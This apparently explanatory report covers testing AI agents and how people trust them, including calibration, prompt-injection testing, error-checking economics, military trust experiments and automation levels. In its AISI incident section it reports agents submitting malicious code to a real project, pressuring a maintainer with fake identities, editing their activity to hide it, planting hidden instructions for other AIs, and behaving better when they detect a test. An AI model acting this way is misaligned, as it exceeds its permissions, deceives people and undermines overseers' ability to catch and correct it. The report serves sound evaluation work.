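Many agents can state how confident they are in an answer. This helps a user only if the stated confidence matches how often the agent is right. For example, answers marked "95 percent sure" should be right about 95 percent of the time. Testers can check this by grouping answers by stated confidence and counting how many in each group are right.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right |
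|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 510 | 85% |
| 75% | 300 | 210 | 70% |
| 55% | 100 | 55 | 55% |

The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 10, 5 and 0 percentage points. Weighted by the number of answers, they average 7.5 points. The largest gap is in the most confident group, whose answers users are least likely to check.

A small average gap between confidence and accuracy is not enough to show when the agent can be relied on. This agent is right 77.5 percent of the time. If it had given that figure as its confidence in every answer, the gap would be zero, but its user would have no help in deciding which answers to check. The result also applies only if future questions resemble the test questions, because an agent can be well calibrated on familiar material but overconfident on new material.

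Asking an agent to grade its own work is risky for similar reasons. Ding and colleagues cite a chemistry system whose developers found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell its own correct results from flawed ones. GPT-4 is an old model, but current models still preferred their own output to better work by humans in Epoch's November 2026 tests, which Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*.

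### Changed conditions and deliberate attack

An agent that performs well under the conditions its developers expected may fail when those conditions change. David Ware, a McKinsey partner, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a targeting model trained on historical data will be biased towards that data. The data becomes less useful if an enemy adopts new camouflage or vehicles. Testers can check for this weakness by using data collected after the training data, withholding a sensor feed, or supplying an outdated map. They should record whether the agent stops and asks for help or continues as normal.

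Attackers look for the agent's weaknesses. In one common method, prompt injection, they hide instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email, web page or code file. An agent that processes invoices might read one containing an instruction to change the supplier's bank details. Testers can plant harmless instructions of this kind and count how often the agent follows them. They also need to check what the agent's permissions would have let it do, since a successful attack on an agent that can only draft replies does less harm than one on an agent that can make payments.

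The 3/*n* rule does not apply to deliberate attacks, because it assumes that future cases resemble the test cases and an attacker will look for cases that do not. An attacker can also try repeatedly. If an attack works one time in 500, an attacker who sends 500 messages has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A low success rate in testing therefore gives little assurance unless something limits the number of attempts or the damage from a success.

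### Measurements from 2026

Epoch's tests are closer to what employers need than most benchmarks are. Epoch gave models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged them by the standard it expects of employees. In November, none of six models met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent of it, 17 points less than Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's general index. Hong also found that two Claude models reached the level of a contractor in analyzing a data center. In research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and stop at a first attempt.

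An agent can score 65 percent on a set of tasks without producing any work that is ready to use. In the October tests of earlier models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65 percent on the items Epoch would use to grade an employee, but Hong and colleagues point out that a manager would have rejected or sent back their work on every task. They suspect that the models earned many of their points on easier items, such as proposing a research direction, and fewer on turning it into a workable experiment.

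The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgment. Epoch removed basic chart-making from the tests because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. By Epoch's standard, the model could be relied on for this one narrow task, although it failed broader tasks that included it.

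Two other 2026 results, both for Claude Fable 5, show how much a score depends on the test. The Remote Labor Index gives agents complete freelance projects in fields such as architecture and video, and human judges compare the results with a paid professional's work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8 percent of projects, up from 2.5 percent for the best agent when the index first appeared. Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move* reports that the model "reliably" solved 57.8 percent of the business tasks in the company's own benchmark. Neither figure measures Fable 5's reliability in general or predicts how it would perform in a hospital or at an air base.

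Even a high score on such a test would leave much of a job untested. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed the Remote Labor Index and two similar benchmarks. They expect progress on these benchmarks to go along with real usefulness, but note that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. An employee often has to work out what the task is, whom to ask and which instructions are out of date.

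### When a check is worth its cost

Work that falls short of the standard can still save time if a person can find and fix the mistakes cheaply. Checking an output pays, on average, when

*e* × *c* × *L* > *K*

where *e* is the chance that the output is wrong, *c* the chance that a check catches the error, *L* the loss from an error that gets through, and *K* the cost of the check. Suppose an agent makes an error in 2 percent of payments, a reviewer catches 80 percent of the errors, and each one missed costs $1,000. The check saves 2% × 80% × $1,000 = $16 per payment. If it costs $5, it is worth doing.

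The result depends heavily on how many errors the reviewer catches. If the reviewer caught fewer than 25 percent, the same check would cost more than it saved. Major General Luke Cropsey, who ran the Air Force's battle-network programs, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that restricting AI to narrow uses lets operators keep "a fairly good intuition" of what the results should look like. In effect, this keeps *c* high, because a reviewer who has no idea what the answer should be may catch few errors.

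The formula leaves out the harm a check can do. If the reviewer also rejects 1 percent of correct payments, and each mistaken rejection costs $100 to sort out, the real cost of the check rises from $5 to about $6. The formula also assumes that once the reviewer has found an error, someone has time to correct it and can do so at no cost.

Good confidence estimates make checking cheaper. If the agent marks 20 percent of its payments as doubtful, and 8 percent of these are wrong, compared with 0.5 percent of the rest, the overall error rate is still 2 percent. Checking a doubtful payment then saves $64 on average, while checking one of the others saves $4, which is less than the check costs. Over 100 payments, checking everything saves $1,100 after the cost of the checks, and checking only the doubtful ones saves $1,180. If the agent is overconfident, however, the unchecked payments will contain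 more errors than the organization has allowed for.

The rule uses averages, which are a poor guide to rare disasters. Suppose an error occurs once in 100,000 uses and costs $10 million. A $5 check that catches 80 percent of such errors saves an average of $80 per use, but it still misses one disaster in five. The rule can justify the check without establishing that the agent is safe enough to use with it. The officials who approve the system have to decide that.

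### Harmful conduct by a capable agent

An agent can also pursue its task competently by means that nobody authorized. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, saw this happen in July 2026. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times across seven models, which had to solve a challenge on a simulated network, such as finding a protected piece of data. To see the most the models could do, staff allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters.

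In 10 of the runs, an agent acted against real people or organizations outside the exercise. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, the agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also tried to plant hidden instructions for other AI systems, so agents can carry out prompt injection as well as fall victim to it.

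The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. The activity had begun on July 25. AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers on July 28 and contained the incident within about an hour.

AISI concluded that the agent did all this to complete the exercise. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. But it behaved the same way in some runs where it had the instructions it needed. Nobody had told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to stay off the wider internet, because AISI had not previously thought such instructions clearly necessary for models with alignment training.

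A few trials could easily have missed the problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also records that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. If the runs were independent, a tester who ran the exercise only five times would have had about a 31 percent chance of seeing no such actions. The results also do not establish that the other five models are reliable. They shared 44 runs, an average of about nine each, and nine clean runs are compatible with a rate as high as 28 percent. The runs were not all independent, since some agents found and used accounts and materials that an earlier agent had left for them.

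A more capable agent normally makes fewer errors, but its unauthorized actions can be more likely to succeed. AISI warned that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. The agent also tried to manipulate the reviewer, so a catch rate measured on ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong figure in a spreadsheet, may not hold for this kind of conduct. Any resulting loss may fall on people who never agreed to the risk.

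*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the exercise in a simulated environment to examine whether Mythos 5 had taken its targets for part of the simulation. The model's reasoning often did treat the people as simulated, but the justifications it gave were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that doing so would harm real people. An agent can therefore answer questions about its limits correctly and still exceed them in practice. Other companies' models showed similar results, though the problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

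AISI (2026) reports that, in follow-up work, telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attack. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but their outputs also more often included statements that they were being tested. This improvement is hard to interpret because a model that behaves well when it detects a test may behave worse in ordinary use.

Anthropic accepted part of the blame in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which covers the AISI incident and three others in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems after a misconfiguration in a test environment. Anthropic attributes the incidents to weak operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. A company has little reason to exaggerate such faults in its own product.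 But all of these incidents occurred with safeguards switched off, and AISI cannot yet say how likely such behavior is elsewhere.

An organization testing its own agent should score how the agent behaves separately from whether it completes the task. If the agent exceeds its permissions to finish the task, the run is a failure, however good the output. AISI's experience also suggests testing the agent in a sealed environment on some tasks it cannot complete within its limits, and recording whether it stops and reports the problem.

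### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

No set of tests can cover every situation, so developers also argue from indirect evidence that their models are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe misalignment across a model's whole behavior is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also argues that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. One limitation it lists is that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

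METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, though they called this their best guess. They based it mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

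The review was fairly lightweight and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it or removed passages but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues state that they changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's review.

For an organization that wants to deploy an agent, the reasons behind METR's verdict matter more than the verdict. If a model is safe mainly because it cannot do much harm, each more capable version is less reassuring, even as the error rate falls. METR was also considering catastrophic harm. An agent that poses little risk of that may still exceed its permissions in a payroll office or on a military network, so the organization has to test for this under its own conditions.

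## How people adjust their trust: the experimental evidence

Tests can measure how often an agent fails, but the people who work with it seldom have those results in mind. They decide whether to trust it based on its recent performance, what others have told them about it, and how sure they are of their own answer. Experiments can separate these influences. In the usual design, a person answers a question, receives advice that the researchers have made right or wrong, and may then change the answer.

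### West Point cadets and civilians

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 civilians. The cadets took part in May 2025. The civilians were people aged 25 or under who had been to university, selected from a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries.

Participants used the taper of an aircraft's wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, they completed ten timed ones, five easier and five harder. In most rounds they gave an answer, received advice from a supposed AI algorithm or human analyst, and could then keep or change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and the advice was randomly right or wrong.

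| Outcome in the easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Changed to the AI's wrong answer, as a share of all these rounds | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Changed to the AI's wrong answer, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Kept their answer after correct advice, as a share of all these rounds | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) |

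The top two rows describe the same behavior with different denominators. The 3.9 and 9.0 percent figures include rounds in which the AI was right, when nobody could have followed wrong advice. Since the AI was wrong about half the time, excluding those rounds roughly doubles the rates. The adjusted estimates come from 870 rounds with wrong advice and account for differences in age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI. They are more useful to someone deploying an AI aid because they estimate how often users will follow its advice when it is wrong. The 95 percent confidence intervals for cadets (4.4 to 12.1 percent) and civilians (15.0 to 21.3 percent) do not overlap.

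Kahn and colleagues left out the harder rounds because one of the aircraft's features was hidden in them, so participants could not check the advice. Their result therefore applies to situations in which a person can catch an error in the advice.

The bottom row, which Kahn and colleagues call algorithm aversion, is harder to interpret. They conclude that both groups were much more likely to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice, but the totals appear to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. Four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so 702 civilians with five easier rounds each should have produced about 1,560 easier rounds with AI advice, close to the 1,592 in the study. If the totals do include rounds of agreement, civilians would be counted as averse to algorithms even when they identified the aircraft correctly, heard the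 AI agree and kept their answer.

If the AI was right in about half of the 1,592 rounds, the 718 unchanged answers would mean that civilians "rejected" some 90 percent of its correct advice. That is believable only if many of them had been right from the start. People who seldom change their answers would score a little under 50 percent on this measure, whatever they thought of AI. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. Counting only the rounds in which the person was wrong and the AI was right would measure underreliance more closely.

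The same problem probably makes the cadets' advantage look smaller than it was. Wrong advice can mislead only someone who started with the right answer, and cadets started with the right answer more often. In the practice rounds, they identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly, while civilians identified 52 percent, barely better than chance. If those scores held in the easier rounds, wrong advice overturned about 11 percent of the cadets' right answers and 35 percent of the civilians'. This estimate is rough, but it also suggests that skill at the task, rather than military training, may explain the difference, since people who can do a task have less reason to defer. The gap between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, which counts against that explanation, although five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

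Chatbots became widespread in the three years between the surveys, which also makes the two groups harder to compare. Kahn and colleagues argue that the aircraft task does not depend on knowledge of technology, that the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little, and that training is the most important difference between the groups. If the first argument is right, people's ability to identify aircraft should not have changed, but their willingness to take advice from an AI might have. Kahn and colleagues accept that the later date accounts for some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI. The cadets were also volunteers from a single American academy, and 72 percent were men, compared with 43 percent of the civilians. The study is good evidence that these future officers followed wrong advice less often than these civilians did, but it cannot show that West Point's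 teaching was the reason.

Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested. The description made almost no difference to the civilians. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Giving weight to testing is sensible, but in this experiment the "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other, because chance determined which advice was right. Officers who base their trust on a system's test record will be well calibrated only if the testing was good.

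### A little knowledge of AI

The full 2022 survey suggests that AI most easily influences people who know a little about it. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, scored the 9,000 participants on their knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. Participants with the lowest scores had a 20 percent chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25 percent for those with moderate scores and 16 percent for those with the highest.

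Horowitz and Kahn attribute the curve to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. By this explanation, complete novices are wary of AI, beginners are impressed by it, and experienced people know when to question it. But the researchers counted every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. The peak therefore shows that AI advice had the most influence on people with moderate scores, and some of that influence may have improved their answers. Also, only 25 participants reached the top of the scale by answering both knowledge questions correctly.

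The curve has not clearly reappeared in a military sample. In the comparison of cadets and civilians, background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. But the analysis tested only for a steady rise or fall, so it could have missed a peak in the middle.

People in the 2022 survey also relied more on advice when they had less reason to rely on themselves. They changed their answers about 3 to 4 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, which gave them less time or hid more of the aircraft. Each correct answer they gave during practice lowered the rate by about one point. These effects are small but desirable, because a person who is struggling has more to gain from advice. Relying more on advice becomes dangerous, however, when the conditions that make the task hard for the person also make the agent less accurate, as fog might.

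People also judged human and AI advisers by different standards. When the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, participants changed their answers most often for a human, but when it described testing as unfinished, they changed them more often for an AI. If an armed force issues an experimental agent with a warning that testing is incomplete, users may therefore discount the warning.

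### Officers, targeting staff and trainee gunners

Senior officers say their trust depends on what an agent is for and who might be harmed. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Each officer read descriptions of hypothetical military AI systems that varied at random in nine respects, such as precision, purpose and regulation, and rated how much they would trust each one. Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

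Trust averaged 0.70 for systems with the highest precision and 0.59 for those with the lowest. It was 0.68 for systems that shared control with people and 0.59 for fully autonomous ones. Officers also trusted manually operated systems less, so more human control did not always raise trust. Trust fell most, to an average of 0.47, for systems that caused the most civilian casualties. International and American regulation both raised trust, but it made no clear difference whether an adversary or an ally had adopted the same technology.

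These officers will help decide which agents their services adopt, so their stated attitudes matter in themselves. But the survey gave them no agent to use, so it measured trust rather than reliance. The results are also averages over hypothetical systems, some implausible, such as a communications relay that causes civilian deaths.

Two other experiments gave military participants more realistic decision aids. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of a decision-support system used in real targeting and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike based on information from human intelligence officers than from the system, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage.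 The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias.

The study compared approvals across two sources and does not establish whether those approvals were right. Refusing a strike because a machine proposed it, when the strike might kill many civilians, could be excessive distrust or the scrutiny that commanders want. Closing the gap in approvals between the sources is an improvement only if the strikes that people then approve are sound. Shereshevsky warns that this is one study with clear limitations.

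The finding also seems to conflict with reports from Gaza. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) quoted the paper's account of reports that Israeli operators approved some targets from a system called Lavender in as little as 20 seconds. The reader also wondered whether personnel behave differently when they know researchers are watching. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports about Lavender were probably wrong, and that its use reflected the level of confidence commanders had agreed to accept. If so, the experiment and the war are hard to compare, because an individual may be wary of a machine's recommendation and still approve it quickly because he is following the rules.

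*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, found that an AI aid had no detectable effect on the decisions of officer cadets in Australia, whether the aid was right or wrong. The 81 cadets acted as gunners protecting a patrol. Each watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared, sometimes with a weapon and sometimes with a camera or phone, and decided whether to shoot. Some clips carried correct or incorrect labels like those of object-recognition software.

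Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets were confident in what they could see for themselves. With 81 participants, the experiment could have missed a small effect, which would still matter in a decision to kill. The labels also only named objects and did not recommend whether to shoot. A gunner who can plainly see a rifle does not need software to identify it, so the result may not apply to aids that report things a person cannot see, which armed forces have the most to gain from.

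### Following a machine that has failed

Most of the best-known evidence for excessive trust comes from civilians. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette and colleagues had a robot guide volunteers to a meeting room, which it did badly for half of them. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm, and the robot pointed the way out. All 26 participants followed it, including those who had watched it fail minutes earlier. In small follow-up trials, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people did not leave the way they had come in.

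People in smoke have little time to think, so it is easy to follow a robot that appears to know the building. The participants may also have assumed that nobody would install an emergency robot that did not work, which is the kind of trust in purpose that Lee and See describe. But they were volunteers in a university study and may have trusted the researchers to keep them safe. The experiment shows that a recent failure does not always stop people from following a machine, but it is poor evidence of how often soldiers would follow a faulty robot under fire.

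A long run of good performance can also make people check less. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, *Automation bias and Verification Complexity*, which concluded that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was "constantly highly accurate" than with one whose accuracy varied. Kahn and colleagues infer that higher accuracy makes automation bias more likely. The comparison doesn't quite show this, because people using a variable aid also regularly see that it can fail. Automation bias may depend instead on how long it has been since people last saw an error.

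A more reliable aid can let fewer errors through even if its users miss a larger share of its failures. Suppose one aid fails in 10 percent of cases and its users miss 30 percent of the failures, while another fails in 1 percent and its users miss 80 percent. In 1,000 cases, 30 errors get through with the first aid and 8 with the second. The second aid is still safer unless its failures are much more harmful. But someone who assumed that users would still catch 70 percent of failures would have expected only 3 errors with the second aid.

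Lyell and Coiera also connect automation bias with the mental effort of checking. People with a heavy workload have less effort to spare for checking, and an aid that seldom fails gives them little reason to check. Their review drew on several fields, so the finding does not rest only on laboratory students. The West Point experiment did not test for this effect, because no cadet worked with an aid long enough to see that it seldom failed.

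### Losing confidence after an error

Other experiments have found the opposite reaction to a machine's mistakes. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2014), who introduced the term "algorithm aversion", had participants watch an algorithm make forecasts, a person make them, both, or neither. Participants then chose whose future forecasts would determine their pay. Those who had seen the algorithm forecast were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the person. People lost confidence in the algorithm more quickly than in a human forecaster who made the same mistake.

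Horowitz and Kahn cite similar research in which people distrusted a normally reliable system after it failed once. Lushenko cites evidence that high initial trust in AI erodes as users see it underperform. But the effect is not universal. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) describes earlier work in which people preferred advice from an "expert system" to the same advice from a human, and still preferred it after seeing the system err. In the paper's own experiments, people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm.

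That preference weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. It was also weaker among professionals who made forecasts as part of their work. They gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did and were less accurate as a result. Expertise may therefore protect people from bad advice but also lead them to reject good advice. This is a particular concern for armed forces, whose most experienced people often have the authority to ignore an agent.

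People may compare the machine with their alternatives, which would help reconcile the evacuation and forecasting experiments. In the smoky corridor, the alternative to following the robot was to find a way out alone. In the forecasting experiments, participants had time to think and could choose another forecaster. The gunners in Australia could look for themselves. This explanation fits the results, but none of these experiments varied only the quality of the alternative.

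People can also react to the same situation in opposite ways. The National Academies describe studies in which highly reliable automation failed and some users kept their trust while others lost it. Users' general tendency to trust did not explain this split well. After an accident, a unit's average trust may therefore look reasonable even though some operators have stopped using the agent and others have learned nothing from the failure.

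### The USS *Vincennes*

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues use the case to show that algorithm aversion can be as harmful as automation bias. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, and the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

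The Navy's official investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports part of that account. Aegis recorded the aircraft climbing and transmitting a code that civilian aircraft use, but crew members reported that it was descending and had transmitted a code associated with Iranian fighters. The investigators concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. They thought that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role.

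But Aegis supplied altitude, speed and transponder data from which people had to identify the aircraft. It had not told them that the aircraft was an airliner. The captain was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and depended largely on what his crew told him. The investigation does not describe anyone considering and rejecting a recommendation from the system. Crew members expected an attack and reported the data in a way that fitted that expectation.

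The *Vincennes* crew therefore clearly disregarded accurate system data, but this is weak evidence that they distrusted the system. The difference affects the remedy, because telling a crew to trust Aegis more would not help an operator who believes he is reporting exactly what it shows.

### Supervising an agent's finished work

In the experiments on advice, people usually formed an opinion before they heard the machine's, but someone who supervises a current agent often starts with the agent's finished work. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people catch errors in that position. The study gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short tasks to complete with a coding agent.

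The agent wrote correct code for two of the tasks. For two others, its code failed an automatic check, and a comment explained what was wrong. The remaining two had silent failures, in which the code passed the check but broke one of the task's requirements. The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic functions and that passing it did not guarantee correct code.

Participants fixed the silent failure in 28 of 71 cases, or 39 percent. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was almost the same whether or not they had fixed the failure, so a manager would have learned very little by asking these programmers if they were sure of their work.

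In 65 of the 71 cases, people did something beyond the compulsory check, such as reading the code or running an example. But in 23 cases they did only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to review its own work. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the example might not expose that mistake, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

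In 35 cases, participants ran a test whose result could have revealed the failure. They recognized the failure in 30 of these cases and fixed it in 26. In the five cases where they missed it, they had the evidence on the screen but misread it. To catch a silent failure, participants therefore had to think of what might be wrong, test for it, and understand the result. Records of how often people inspect an agent's work would not show whether they did all three.

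More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent failures. Beginners fixed 17 percent, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, but only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. If this holds more widely, organizations should choose supervisors for their knowledge of the work rather than their experience with agents.

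Time spent on a task was a better indicator than confidence of whether participants had recognized the silent failure. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognized it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. They may have spent some of the extra time fixing the code, so this difference does not show that making people wait would improve their checking.

Visible failures made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent failures that came directly after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had done one task correctly in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive. Over the whole session, participants fixed about the same share of silent failures after seeing a visible one (40 percent) as before (39 percent). The pattern still helps explain how the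 same person can be suspicious of an agent right after an error and careless an hour later.

Interviews with 12 regular users of generative AI found a similar pattern in everyday work. They said they checked less when they were in a hurry, when little was at stake, or when the AI had been doing well. One described starting out carefully and then becoming "mindless" once the system had proved itself. Another recalled that a citation to a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it". Sometimes this was a deliberate and reasonable way to save effort. But some users said they had not noticed their attention slipping at the time, which limits how much interviews can reveal about it.

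The share of silent failures that participants fixed ranged from 8 percent on one task to 75 percent on another, so the 39 percent average depends on the choice of tasks and is not a general rate for catching errors. The share fixed rose from 28 percent in the first half of the session to 51 percent in the second, after participants had seen their earlier results, though practice could also explain the improvement. Some participants said they would have checked more carefully if the work had mattered.

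Dissanayake and colleagues studied civilians, so their findings need testing on soldiers who supervise agents. The West Point cadets' low error rate offers little reassurance about such work, because the cadets had already given their own answers, and wrong advice led to an error only when a cadet abandoned one. A staff officer who receives a finished plan from an agent has not worked out her own answer first, and has to find the flaw in the plan before she can reject it.

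### Whether the combination beats the better partner

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a review of 106 experiments that Mishra and colleagues cite, found that people and AI together did better on average than people alone but fell about 0.23 standard deviations short of whichever did better alone. On average, then, the combinations lacked the advantage over both partners that might lead an organization to accept some overreliance and underreliance.

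The average combines gains and losses. When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together tended to outperform either alone, but when the AI was better, adding people tended to lower its performance. A likely reason is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong. Losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, while results were more promising for tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images.

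In a more recent experiment on used-car decisions by Mishra and colleagues, people who saw the AI's advice were also right less often than the AI alone. As agents improve, there will be more tasks where a person's changes do more harm than good on average. An organization may still want someone to prevent a few very harmful errors, even if that person introduces some ordinary ones, but it then has to show that the person does prevent the very harmful errors.

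The experiments in the 2024 review predate current agents, and *Looks Fine to Me* only partly addresses this limitation. In its tasks with a silent failure, the agent's code was always wrong, so the agent alone would have scored zero, and people raised that to 39 percent. Judging whether the combination was better overall would also require knowing how well the programmers did without the agent and how often they damaged correct code.

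The military experiments do not show whether a soldier and an AI together outperform the better of the two alone. The Israeli study had no correct answers against which to score approvals. The Australian study compared decisions made with and without labels, but the labels were not decisions that could be scored as the AI's own performance. For now, armed forces have to rely on civilian evidence that human-AI combinations usually perform worse than the better partner alone.

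An experiment with a single task can also miss the main benefit of an agent. The National Academies point out that relying on AI can be reasonable even when it does a task worse than a person would, if this frees the person for more important work. An analyst who leaves routine images to a slightly inferior agent may spend the time saved on the few images that could lead to war. To measure that benefit, researchers would have to score everything the analyst does during a shift, including work done without the agent.

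## Dividing work and authority between person and agent

An analyst who leaves routine images to an agent has given it authority over them, even if nobody wrote that down. An organization can make this choice deliberately by deciding, for each action, whether the agent may take it alone, must wait for a person's permission (an approval step), or must leave it to a person. An agent that handles purchasing might compare prices alone, place an order only after a manager agrees, and leave the decision to drop a supplier to the manager.

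How much authority an agent gets should depend on its error rate, whether someone would notice a mistake in time, and whether anyone could undo it. A manager can correct a bad price comparison before ordering, but a payment to a fraudster may be unrecoverable within an hour.

### Four stages of a task

*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analyzing it, deciding what to do, and acting on the decision. Each stage can have its own level of automation, so a buyer cannot tell from a label such as "semi-autonomous" which parts of a job the machine has taken over.

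One scale of automation has ten levels and fits decisions and actions best. At level 1 the person gets no help. At level 4 the computer suggests one option, at level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a set time. At level 10 it acts without regard to the person. The levels can differ within one machine, as two hypothetical systems show.

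| Stage | Invoice agent | Air-base defense system |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | High: collects every invoice from email | High: scans the sky with radar and cameras |
| Analysis | High: matches each invoice to an order | Medium: classifies objects but refers doubtful ones to an operator |
| Decision | Medium: recommends paying or querying, and a clerk decides | Low: lists the possible responses, and the operator chooses |
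| Action | High: sends the payment once the clerk approves | High: aims and fires once the operator chooses |

Both systems leave the decision to a person, but both can go wrong before that stage. If the invoice agent matches a bill to the wrong order, the clerk sees a recommendation that looks sensible but rests on a false match. Balis and O'Neill's doubts about levels of autonomy apply here, but the four stages are still a useful checklist because a designer who fills in the table must specify what the person making the decision will be able to see.

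Parasuraman and colleagues were more willing to automate gathering and analyzing information than making decisions. For risky decisions, such as those in air traffic control, they advised that the computer should do no more than suggest an option.

### What higher levels cost when the agent fails

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey, 2014) pooled 18 experiments in which people worked with different degrees of automation. A system had a higher degree of automation if it did more within a stage or extended into a later one. With more automation, routine performance improved and workload tended to fall. But people coped worse when the automation failed, and lost situation awareness, their grasp of what is going on around them.

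The losses were most likely when automation moved from analyzing information to choosing what to do. This may be because someone who receives only an analysis still has to work out the answer, and so stays familiar with the case. The review shows the direction of these effects more reliably than their size, and its experiments predate agents built on language models.

Whether an agent should recommend actions as well as analyze information depends on how often it fails. Suppose staff handle 90 percent of routine cases correctly with an agent that only analyzes, and 96 percent with one that also recommends. When the agent fails, they handle 70 percent correctly with analysis alone and 40 percent with recommendations. If both agents fail equally often, recommendations give better overall results when failures make up less than one case in six. But if a mistake during a failure does ten times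 as much harm as a routine mistake, failures must make up less than about one case in 50.

### Approval before each action

An organization can require the agent to get a person's approval before each action, with a record of who gave it. This suits an agent whose error rate nobody has measured yet.

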